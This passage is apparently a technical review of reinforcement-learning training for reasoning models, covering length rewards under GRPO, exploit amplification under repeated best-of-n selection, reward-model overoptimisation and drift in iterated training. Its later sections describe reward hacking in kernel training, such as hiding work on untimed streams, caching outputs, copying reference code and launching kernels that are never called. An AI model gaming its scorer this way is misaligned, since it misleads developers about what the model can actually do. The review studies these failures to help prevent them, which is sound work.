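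Wei and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with four different targets, leaving the rest of LEAD unchanged. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Target | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.9 | 9,213 |
| Shortest correct answer | 50.0 | 2,611 |
| Median correct answer | 50.1 | 2,990 |
| Average of all answers | 51.5 | 3,230 |
| Average correct answer | 53.4 | 3,714 |

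Using the shortest correct answer as the target produced the shortest outputs and the lowest accuracy. The model's correct answers also stayed further from this target than from the others, as expected when the target is the extreme of a group. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher with the average as the target than with the minimum. Repeated LEAD runs had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The median's poor result is harder to explain, and it suggests that something besides a target's distance from the average also matters.

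### When no answer is correct

Groups without a correct answer need a separate rule for setting the target. Yi and colleagues normally used the average in these groups. In one run, they used the shortest answer instead, keeping the reward for correct answers and the target for other groups the same. Training collapsed within 100 steps.

A feedback loop probably explains this. The altered rule trains the model to write less on every problem it fails. Shorter reasoning then makes it fail more problems, which produces more groups where only brevity earns reward. A target at the average length doesn't start this loop, because outputs lose reward for being either shorter or longer than average.

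In a second run, Yi and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and always targeted the shortest response, whether or not it was correct. This run also collapsed within 100 steps. It is weaker evidence about the target's effect, because training without a reward for correct answers does little to keep a model accurate.

In a third run, Yi and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers but kept the original target. The only remaining information about correctness came from the filter, which let only correct answers set the target length. Accuracy fluctuated wildly, but training continued to work. Each of these tests used one run of the 7-billion-parameter model.

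LEAD handles failed groups by setting the target to the maximum length of 4,000 tokens, so longer attempts earn more. When Wei and colleagues instead gave these groups no length reward, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 52.8% under the usual rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Avoiding pressure towards short failures seems to matter more than encouraging long ones.

### Why a small length weight can act at full strength

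A developer might expect a small length weight to have a small effect. Under GRPO, that is true only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues show what happens when all the answers are correct. Write the reward as 1 + λg, where g is the length score and λ its weight. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ:

A = (λg − λ · mean(g)) / (λ · std(g)) = (g − mean(g)) / std(g)

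A weight of 0.001 therefore gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Suppose a group has eight correct answers, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,010. ShorterBetter gives them rewards of 2 and 1.99, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers, and no length reward, would get the same advantages, so a ten-token difference counts as much here as being correct does there.

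The weight also cancels when every answer is wrong. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would reduce the advantages in the ten-token example to +0.005 and −0.005.

LEAD keeps the division but applies it to correctness and length separately. It then takes a weighted average of the two results and rescales it across the whole batch of problems. In a group where every answer is correct, the correctness part is zero and the length part keeps its weight. That weight started at 0.5, fell to about 0.07 within roughly the first 50 steps, and stayed at about one thirteenth of the weight on correctness.

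LEAD adjusts the weights automatically, favouring whichever reward still varies and has room to improve. Most of the shortening happens early, and the correctness reward dominates afterwards. A fixed schedule can do much the same. When Wei and colleagues lowered the length weight linearly from 0.5 to 0.05 over 50 updates, accuracy after 300 steps was 54.0%, compared with 53.5% for the automatic version. After 450 steps the automatic version led by 53.9% to 52.3%. This was only one pair of runs, so the evidence for this way of weighting the two rewards is weaker than the evidence for separating them.

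Over three runs with the problems in different orders, LEAD averaged 52.9% on the smaller model, about a point above the untrained one. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. LASER-D, a model released by another project, scored 68.7% in the same evaluation with shorter outputs than LEAD's, so shorter outputs don't necessarily reduce accuracy at this size. Its developers had trained it on more problems and allowed 16,000 tokens.

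### Length penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, set out to find why length rewards make training collapse. In this June 2026 study, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for up to 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They changed only the reward. With L as the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, their main series gave

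- a correct answer 1 + 0.3 · (1 − ℓ/L)
- a wrong answer −β · (1 − ℓ/L)

Every output in the right format also earned a fixed bonus. The length scale L never changed, so these runs didn't use a best-sample target. They are still relevant to ShorterBetter because they used the same optimiser and also rewarded short correct answers.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. The two runs with β = 0 used different random seeds.

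| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
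| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues identify two paths to collapse. The first begins with a length penalty on wrong answers. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty steadily favors shorter wrong answers. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, length alone determines the advantages, and even a tiny penalty has its full effect. If each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, 2.8% of groups contain only wrong answers. At 10%, 18.5% do, so falling accuracy would make the collapse worse.

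The mechanism is plausible, but Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge. No advantage in a group of n answers can exceed √(n − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 answers. The problem is that trivial differences in length still produce updates of ordinary size.

The experiments are also weaker evidence for this path than the paper suggests. As printed, the β term penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so it would encourage longer wrong answers. The run with β = 0.10 collapsed later than the run with β = 0.01, which fits the printed formula better than the explanation. The run with β = 0.01 looks almost the same as the second run with no β term, so the bonus for short correct answers might have caused all these collapses.

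Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the other six. These add up to 14 runs, although the paper describes 11 configurations. One of the methods that collapsed, GRPO-LEAD (unrelated to LEAD), gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, so it seems to belong in the second group. The clearest case for the first path is a reward that subtracts 0.3 · ℓ/L from every output, which led accuracy to fall to 68.0% and outputs to shrink to 561 tokens.

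Multiplying the length term by the task reward removes the pressure on wrong answers. Li and colleagues use

r = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ_mean)

Here R is the task reward and ℓ_mean is the group's average length. With α = 0.33, a correct answer earns 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so it never outscores a correct one. With an added length term instead, which also applied to wrong answers, outputs shrank rapidly and task performance fell at every penalty strength tested.

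Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.4% to 60.1% on the 2024 AIME problems, while its outputs shrank from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.0% with fewer than half the tokens. These results are better than those of ShorterBetter and LEAD in Wei and colleagues' tests, though their training allowed outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, four times LEAD's limit.

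### When correct answers become too short

Lee and colleagues describe a second way accuracy can fall, which doesn't require a penalty on wrong answers. In the second run with β = 0, only correct answers received a length bonus. By step 400, average output length had halved and accuracy had dropped by only one point. But the bonus kept rewarding shorter correct answers, and accuracy eventually fell from 88.8% to 59.6% as average outputs shrank from 5,553 to 591 tokens.

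Rewarding the shortest correct answer can make a model too terse on harder problems, probably because of groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, length alone determines the update. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 answers right in 44% of groups. Such groups are most common on the easiest problems, where a terse answer often suffices. Since the same parameters produce every answer, the terse style can spread to problems that need more work.

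The run that Lee and colleagues call stable also lost a lot of accuracy. By step 1,200, its accuracy had fallen from 55.3% before training to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, and from 30.0% to 10.0% on the 2025 AIME. Its MATH-500 score had also begun to drop, so the run may have been heading for the same collapse more slowly. Two seeds and one small model are too few to show how often such collapses happen.

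Lee and colleagues propose ACOER (adaptive correct-only efficiency reward), which gives a length bonus only to correct answers and adds two safeguards. One is a moving budget. The bonus depends on an answer's length relative to

B = max(512, 0.85 × recent average length of correct answers)

The budget stays 15% below the recent average, so it keeps falling as the model's answers get shorter. The formula has no lower limit of its own, so a separate floor stops the budget at 512 tokens. Starting from 5,000 tokens, the budget reaches that floor after about fourteen 15% reductions.

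The other safeguard is an accuracy gate, which adjusts the weight on the length bonus. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each adjustment. If average accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% instead.

ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a cut of 62%, and matched the original model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels in MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training on correctness alone shortened outputs by 26% and kept accuracy at 88.8%, so the length reward doesn't account for the whole reduction.

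I would not rely on the gate to prevent a collapse. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO cancels the weight that the gate adjusts, so the gate can't reduce the pressure to shorten answers. It can also miss a slow decline, because a loss of 1.9 points every 100 steps never triggers it. The logarithm in the printed bonus is undefined for correct answers more than 2% longer than the recent average, unless the budget is at its floor, so the code presumably handles those answers differently. Lee and colleagues report one ACOER run, and one of their two runs without the safeguards also kept most of its MATH-500 accuracy.

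Li and colleagues address the cause more directly in their multiplicative method by dropping groups in which every answer is correct. They also choose the largest α for which a correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. They prove that no α can prevent this for every correct answer. When nearly all the answers in a group are correct, those that are longer than average must get negative advantages, however small the penalty.

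### Choosing a direction for each question

A length penalty can reduce accuracy without causing a collapse. Wei and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter model with DRPO, an earlier method that penalises length only in correct answers. The model's average output fell from 6,631 tokens to 3,466, and its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.0%. The 4,000-token training limit may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

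In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three Qwen3 models and sorted the questions by how often each model solved them. Answer length hardly affected accuracy on questions that a model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. On questions it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for much shorter or much longer answers.

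He and colleagues also trained models with a plain brevity reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus ℓ/L. Under this reward, a wrong answer never scores above a right one. The 4-billion-parameter model's outputs became shorter at first but later grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers did. They suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. A developer who watches only for shrinking outputs would miss this failure.

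Their method, CARE (contrastive accuracy reward estimation), estimates for each question whether longer or shorter answers are currently better. It sorts the group of answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. If the shorter answers are more accurate, CARE subtracts ℓ/L from every answer's reward. If the longer ones are more accurate, it adds ℓ/L. If the halves are equally accurate, the reward depends only on correctness.

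For example, suppose three of the four shortest answers to a question are correct, but only one of the four longest is. The reward then favours shorter answers on that question. If the next policy gets one of the short answers and three of the long ones right, the reward favours longer answers instead. CARE sets no target length, and it stops rewarding brevity on a question when the shorter answers become less accurate.

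The estimate from a single group is noisy. If every answer to a question has an even chance of being correct regardless of length, the shorter and longer halves of a group of eight have the same number of correct answers only 27% of the time. In the other 73%, one half has more by chance. Either half is equally likely to have more, so these errors should mostly cancel over many groups, though they add noise to the updates.

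He and colleagues report up to 37% fewer tokens than the original 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy up to 4 points higher than GRPO's on a 2026 competition. The rule gives no reward for brevity when every answer to a question is correct, because the halves always tie. The model can therefore learn to be brief on these easy questions, where extra text is most clearly wasted, only from its training on other questions.

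## When does selecting the best sample reward exploits?

Repeated selection can spread an exploit from a few outputs to nearly all of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification, a term from a framework by Wang and colleagues. Keeping the highest-scoring outputs is enough to cause it, even if nothing in the training procedure represents the scorer's weakness.

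### From 1% to 99% in three rounds

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are exploits that score higher than any honest output. Best-of-8 selects an exploit whenever the eight samples include one, which happens 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). If the model learns to reproduce the selected outputs exactly, exploits make up 8% of its outputs after one round. A second round is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model and a third to best-of-512, so the share rises to 47% (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) and then to 99% (1 − 0.99⁵¹²).

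The table also shows true quality, in standard deviations above the original model's average. These values rest on the assumptions that the quality of honest outputs is normally distributed, that the score ranks those outputs correctly, and that an exploit has the same true quality as an average output from the original model.

| | Exploits | Average quality, honest outputs | Average quality, all outputs |
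|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 8% | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| After 2 rounds | 47% | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| After 3 rounds | 99% | 3.04 | 0.02 |

After two rounds, nearly half of the outputs are exploits, but average quality has barely dropped because the honest outputs have improved so much. One round later, almost all of the gain in average quality is gone. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the averages gets very little warning.

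Exploits that start out rarer don't take much longer to spread, because each round multiplies their share by about eight while it is small. Starting from one output in 10,000, exploits reach 5% after three rounds, 34% after four and 96% after five.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that even a small share of exploits in the training data can matter. It trains models on a proxy reward and monitors them with a separate true reward. Most off-the-shelf models showed little tendency to exploit the proxy. That changed after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, contained exploits. Later reinforcement learning brought out the exploits strongly. In a controlled follow-up with 2,000 examples per dataset, raising the share of exploits from 5% to 10% or 20% made three small models start exploiting the reward earlier. The examples came from distillation, and the experiment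 had no repeated selection, but a dataset of selected samples with a few exploits is the same kind of imitation set.

### What slows the spread

The calculation requires exploits to outscore all honest work. An exploit that outscores only 90% of it grows from 1% to 3.7% of outputs in the first round, then falls below 0.1% in the second, because the share of higher-scoring honest outputs grows faster. If honest work can match the exploit's score, as when both pass every test, selection preserves the ratio between exploits and the honest outputs that tie with them. A model that starts with ten perfect honest programs for every exploit ends up producing one exploit in eleven outputs.

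The size of the gap between an exploit's reward and the rewards of honest outputs makes no difference to best-of-n, but it matters under softer selection. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, a user picks one of K samples with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. If all honest outputs have the same reward and an exploit's is higher by 0.1, the exploit's share of outputs grows by only 9% a round with K = 8. That share would take about fifty rounds to grow from 1% to half.

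Imperfect imitation also slows the spread of exploits. If each round moves the model only a tenth of the way towards its best-of-8 distribution, exploits take twelve rounds to pass 50%. But returning a stored answer is probably easier to learn than solving the problem, and if so, imitation would favour the exploit.

Checks between rounds can stop the spread if they catch enough exploits. If a developer using best-of-8 removes a fraction c of the selected exploits before training, their share is multiplied by about 8(1 − c) per round while exploits are rare. A check that catches 80% of them still lets the share grow by about 60% a round, while one that catches 90% makes it shrink by about 20%. The break-even catch rate for best-of-n is about 1 − 1/n, which is 87.5% for best-of-8 and 98.4% for best-of-64.

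This assumes that the check misses exploits at random. If it always misses one kind, that kind still grows eightfold each round, even if the overall catch rate is high.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model usually has many small errors rather than a single exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against such a model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and validate proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

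The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve later turns downward. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, the formula gives no gain over the original policy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it in an experiment up to n = 60,000.

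Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores took longer to decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

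Lucky scores alone can't explain the fall in true reward, because true reward still rises with the proxy when the noise is independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

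If imitation is perfect and the reward model stays fixed, repeated best-of-n moves the policy along the best-of-n curve. Each round of best-of-8 soon adds about ln 8, or 2.1 nats, of KL divergence. A developer therefore needs to know how much movement a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of preference data. Their law for the true gain, up to a constant, is

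√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no further true gain. They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Each round of best-of-8 adds ln 8 to K, so the law, taken literally, would require about eight times as many comparisons each round to keep up with the increase in K. But the proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their quality. Comparisons between the latest policy's own outputs might be more useful, and iterated training from human feedback is based on collecting them.

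### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In iterated training, developers collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the total is

k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra βd ln k grows more slowly with each round. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

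Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then took 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against the retrained proxy.

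Retraining the proxy helped, at least when the policy started afresh in each round. The gold score fell below zero once a policy optimized against the first proxy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. With the fourth proxy, the score stayed positive at such distances, even when that proxy was trained only on the latest comparisons.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Much of that benefit probably comes from having more data, since by the last round the pooled set was four times as large as a single round's. A sample drawn from all four rounds, but the same size as one round's data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Averaging the old and new reward models also added little with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling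 the data.

Resetting the policy to the original model at the start of each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of the latest policy's weights and its previous starting point gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

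This is a warning for best-sample training, because a moving anchor also carries the policy forward from round to round. The run that continued from its latest policy most closely matches Gao and colleagues' formula, which predicts a benefit from retraining. That prediction may have failed because the formula assumes short steps between reward models, whereas 6,000 steps were enough to over-optimise the first one. Retraining seems to help most before exploits have spread. Even in the best set-up, gains tailed off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

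Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also reinforce an exploit. The policy determines which outputs the reward model learns from, so its exploits affect the next reward model as well as the current score. In their small simulations, this feedback was most likely to cause problems when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve ordinary iterated training.

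They also tested a correction in a loop close to best-of-n distillation. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight answers per prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one for 500 iterations while also updating the reward model. The correction lowers the scores of answers that the reward model overrates, and the reduction is larger when the score is sensitive to further training. On 817 test questions, a separate judge preferred the corrected model's answer 440 times and the ordinary model's 256 times, and the rest were ties.

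That version selected answers using the simulated human's preferences. This gave it better information than the ordinary method, which may account for much of its lead. A second version, which inferred the reward model's errors from how its scores had changed between updates, won by only 242 to 201. These comparisons support the correction, but they don't show that ordinary training made the language model worse than it was at the start.

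### When an exploit holds the record

With a best-so-far target, a single exploit can set a standard that no legitimate output meets. Suppose an exploit appears once in 10,000 outputs. If the target is the maximum of each group of eight, the exploit distorts about one group in 1,250. Over 10,000 outputs, the exploit has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a best-so-far target then keeps its score indefinitely. Every legitimate output then fails, however good it is. If one output in a later group of eight repeats the exploit, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38.

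A demanding target favours exploits even if the target didn't come from one. Suppose 1% of outputs are exploits that always meet the target. When half of all outputs meet it honestly, exploits make up 2% of the rewarded outputs. If the target rises until only 1% of outputs meet it honestly, the exploits' share is 50%, and at 0.1% it is 91%, even though the scorer and the exploit haven't changed.

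*Kevin* (2025) describes rewarded exploits in training models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The early, smaller models often copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. Attempts to write one usually failed, so the copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation reinforced them further. The project then switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. That model still left the compute-heavy operations in the original PyTorch code and rewrote only simple ones, so the project gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

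Kernel training is a good place to look for false records because its reward is a measured running time. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 250 kernel tasks, with speed-up over a reference program as the reward. A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at once. The model learned to put work on extra streams that the timer did not cover. Of the 250 kernels, 82 did this, and the apparent speed-up was 18-fold although the computation was no faster. The researchers fixed this by making the timer wait for all streams to finish.

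This reward compared each kernel with a fixed program, so the case shows how a false record arises, but only indirectly how that record would affect a best-so-far target. False scores could still influence later attempts, because CUDA-L1 puts earlier programs and their scores into the prompt and favours high-scoring ones. An archive that a search method reuses has the same weakness, so besides fixing the timer, the developer has to rescore or delete the old entries.

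Rejecting implausibly large gains can also remove real improvements. CUDA-L1's median speed-up was 1.42 times, but one legitimate solution was 64 times as fast as its reference. The task was to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the model replaced the full multiplication with one operation per entry. A tenfold cutoff would have removed this solution along with the false 18-fold results.

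*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, sorts the exploits its developers observed into three families:

- Concurrency exploits hide running time from the timer, as in CUDA-L1. One countermeasure is to monitor the number of threads.
- Caching exploits take advantage of the fact that the benchmark times the same kernel repeatedly. The program stores its output and returns it on later runs.
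- Environment manipulation changes the conditions of the test.

The benchmark runs submissions in a sandbox designed to resist these tricks. Because new tricks still appear, a person reviews every solution before it can become a new scoring baseline. When the target is the best score so far, this is the right step for a labor-intensive check because only candidate records need it. By the formula for expected records, an unchanged policy produces fewer than ten records in 10,000 draws on average.

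A scorer can have weak points other than timing. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits, and in most of them the original code still does the computation. One adds a kernel that returns its input unchanged, another runs a kernel and ignores the result, and a third defines a kernel that it never calls. Such programs can pass a correctness test, so the scorer also has to check that the new kernel does the computation. *Dr. Kernel* adds a check for hacking to training, but also describes "lazy" optimisation, in which the kernel is correct and not an exploit but is too trivial to give a meaningful speed-up.

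### Do ranks protect against exploits?

Ranks protect against inflated scores. For example, a group might contain seven legitimate kernels with speed-ups from 1.0 to 1.6 and one exploit with a false speed-up of 18.

| Kernel | Advantage from raw speed-up | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit, 18 | +2.64 | +1.53 |
| Best honest kernel, 1.6 | −0.32 | +1.09 |
| Worst honest kernel, 1.0 | −0.43 | −1.53 |

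When advantages are computed from raw scores, the exploit leaves the best and worst honest kernels with almost the same negative advantage, so training makes both less likely. Using ranks instead still gives the best honest kernel a large positive advantage, but the exploit gets a larger one because it still ranks first.

Sessa and colleagues conjectured that BOND's rank-based reward would resist exploits better than ordinary training. The two can be compared exactly for a single round. Under ordinary training with a KL penalty of strength b, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/b), where r is the output's reward, then rescales. If exploits make up 1% of outputs and their reward is 10b above that of honest work, the optimal policy produces exploits 99.6% of the time. Best-of-8 can't raise any output's probability more than eightfold, so exploits can make up at most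 8% of outputs, whatever their reward. With a fixed anchor, this limit holds however long training continues.

A moving anchor removes this limit. In the first round, the best 1% of honest outputs grow almost as fast as the exploits, reaching 7% of all outputs. They reach 25% after the second round, then fall to 0.6% after the third, when exploits make up 99%. The exploits' small advantage from ranking first applies again every round, and the honest outputs cannot overtake them.

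J-BOND, the practical version, has one more safeguard. Its policy gradient penalizes an output by ln 16 if it scores below both of two anchor samples and by 0 otherwise, so an exploit gets no more reward than any other output that beats at least one anchor. But J-BOND also imitates the better of the two anchors, and an exploit outscores any output that isn't one. Sessa and colleagues' plots of reward against KL divergence can't settle the conjecture either, because they show the proxy reward, which an exploit would inflate.

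Converting scores to ranks does not help when the scorer puts outputs in the wrong order. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) documents this problem in a related method, where a teacher model scores a student's own responses. The researchers sorted the responses into ten equal groups by the teacher's average score. In one setting, higher groups contained more correct answers and no severe repetition. In another, correctness was close to zero even in the top group, and responses became longer and more repetitive from the bottom group to the top. Ranking would preserve that order, so best-of-n would still select the repetitive responses.

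## Does repeated selection change behaviour that nobody selected for?

Repeated selection can change a model in three ways that the reward doesn't measure. The model can lose a skill, produce less varied outputs, or show more of a trait such as wordiness. These forms of drift have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### How an unrewarded trait moves

Take any trait that can be written as a number, such as an answer's length, and call it g(y) for an output y. Let W(y) be the factor by which one round of selection and training multiplies the probability of y. These factors average 1 over the model's outputs, because the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The new average of the trait is E[g·W], so

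change in the average of g = E[g·W] − E[g] = Cov(g, W)

In the Price equation from biology, the effect of selection on a trait's average depends on the covariance between the trait and being selected. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to be selected, and zero when the trait is uncorrelated with selection. Answers therefore get longer if longer answers score higher, whether or not anyone wanted long answers.

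If training copies the selected outputs exactly, a trait independent of the score does not change. Ferbach and colleagues prove a strong form of this for their loop of user-picked samples, where the top-scoring outputs that survive keep their original proportions to one another. Real training copies a finite sample imperfectly, so unrelated traits can also change by chance.

Weak correlations add up over many rounds. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and a judge picks a long answer over a short one 60% of the time. Best-of-2 training then raises the share of long answers to 55% after one round, 65% after three and 89% after ten.

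### Wordiness under preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a reference model. In the iterated version, the latest model writes the answers for each new set of pairs.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a 7-billion-parameter model in repeated rounds, using a reward model to rank the answers. Without a length penalty, the model's win rate and the length of its answers rose together. By the third round, its answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's, and its win rate was far lower after correcting for length, so much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. With a length penalty, the corrected and uncorrected win rates were both about 50%.

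Answer length can grow just as fast when the model ranks its own answers. A DPO-trained model gives each answer an implicit reward, based on how much more probable the answer is under that model than under the reference model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this reward to choose the pairs for the next round. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so training on them would have taught the model to write longer answers, which would then have supplied the pairs for the following round. With a small length penalty in the reward, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

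Closing the average gap removes most of the overall pressure towards longer answers. Lengths could still change on some kinds of prompt, because selection could favour longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

### Skills that fade between rounds

Meta encountered a different kind of drift in 2023 while training Llama 2, an open language model. It trained a series of chat versions with human feedback, most of which relied on rejection sampling (another name for best-of-n distillation), with a reward model scoring the samples.

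Up to the third version, the models were trained to imitate samples from the preceding version only. They kept improving overall, but the third was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds and reported that this improved performance considerably and addressed the regression. They had noticed the rhyming problem by reading outputs, and they published no figures for the loss or the recovery.

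Overall scores did not reveal any problem. At about the same point in the series, Meta's own reward models began scoring Llama 2's answers above ChatGPT's more than half of the time, for both helpfulness and safety.

Each new Llama 2 version started again from the base model, not from the previous version's weights, so the loss probably came through the training data. Suppose each round passes on 80% of the skill present in its training data. If the model trains only on the newest samples, 51% of the skill is left after three rounds and 11% after ten. Training on equal amounts from every round so far slows the loss but doesn't stop it, leaving 67% after three rounds and 54% after ten.

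A similar loss appears in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, even with the length penalty. The average reward of the model's answers rose from −6.57 in the first round to −4.31 in the third. Over the same rounds, its average score on six standard tests fell only from 69.9 to 68.7, but its score on one of them fell from 73.7 to 65.8, while the average of the other five rose slightly. A developer who looks only at the overall average could easily miss the loss.

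### Copying without selecting

A developer can measure how much drift comes from copying alone by leaving out the selection. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, training models on their predecessors' unfiltered outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers first trained a model to show one of seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), misaligned advice, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. The model then wrote new examples, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on them. That copy wrote the examples for the next cycle, and so on. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait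 as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

In most runs, the trait that nobody selected for stayed about the same or faded. The bliss trait held steady with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. But the lucky trait grew in runs that started from 24 examples and used 30 or 40 per cycle. It faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle when there were 26 starting examples instead of 24.

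Roe and colleagues also trained models to continue free-form documents instead of answering questions, as a small imitation of learning from web text. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In the question-answering runs, growth usually depended on chance. When the researchers repeated the runs that had shown growth, using the same first model but new random seeds, the lucky trait grew in none of ten attempts and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the first model too, none of the repeats reproduced the growth.

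The Price equation predicts most of this. Without selection, W(y) is 1 for every output and the covariance is zero, so only copying errors can change the trait. With 30 examples per cycle, those errors are large. They usually weaken the trait because each cycle trains a new copy of the initial model, which lacks the trait and learns it incompletely. This weakening can remove wanted skills as well as unwanted traits, which is probably what happened to Llama 2's rhymes.

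These experiments show that training on a model's own outputs isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. They leave out selection that favours outputs with the trait, which is the part of best-sample training most likely to amplify it, so they can't show that a trait stays at the same level under such selection.

### When traits did grow

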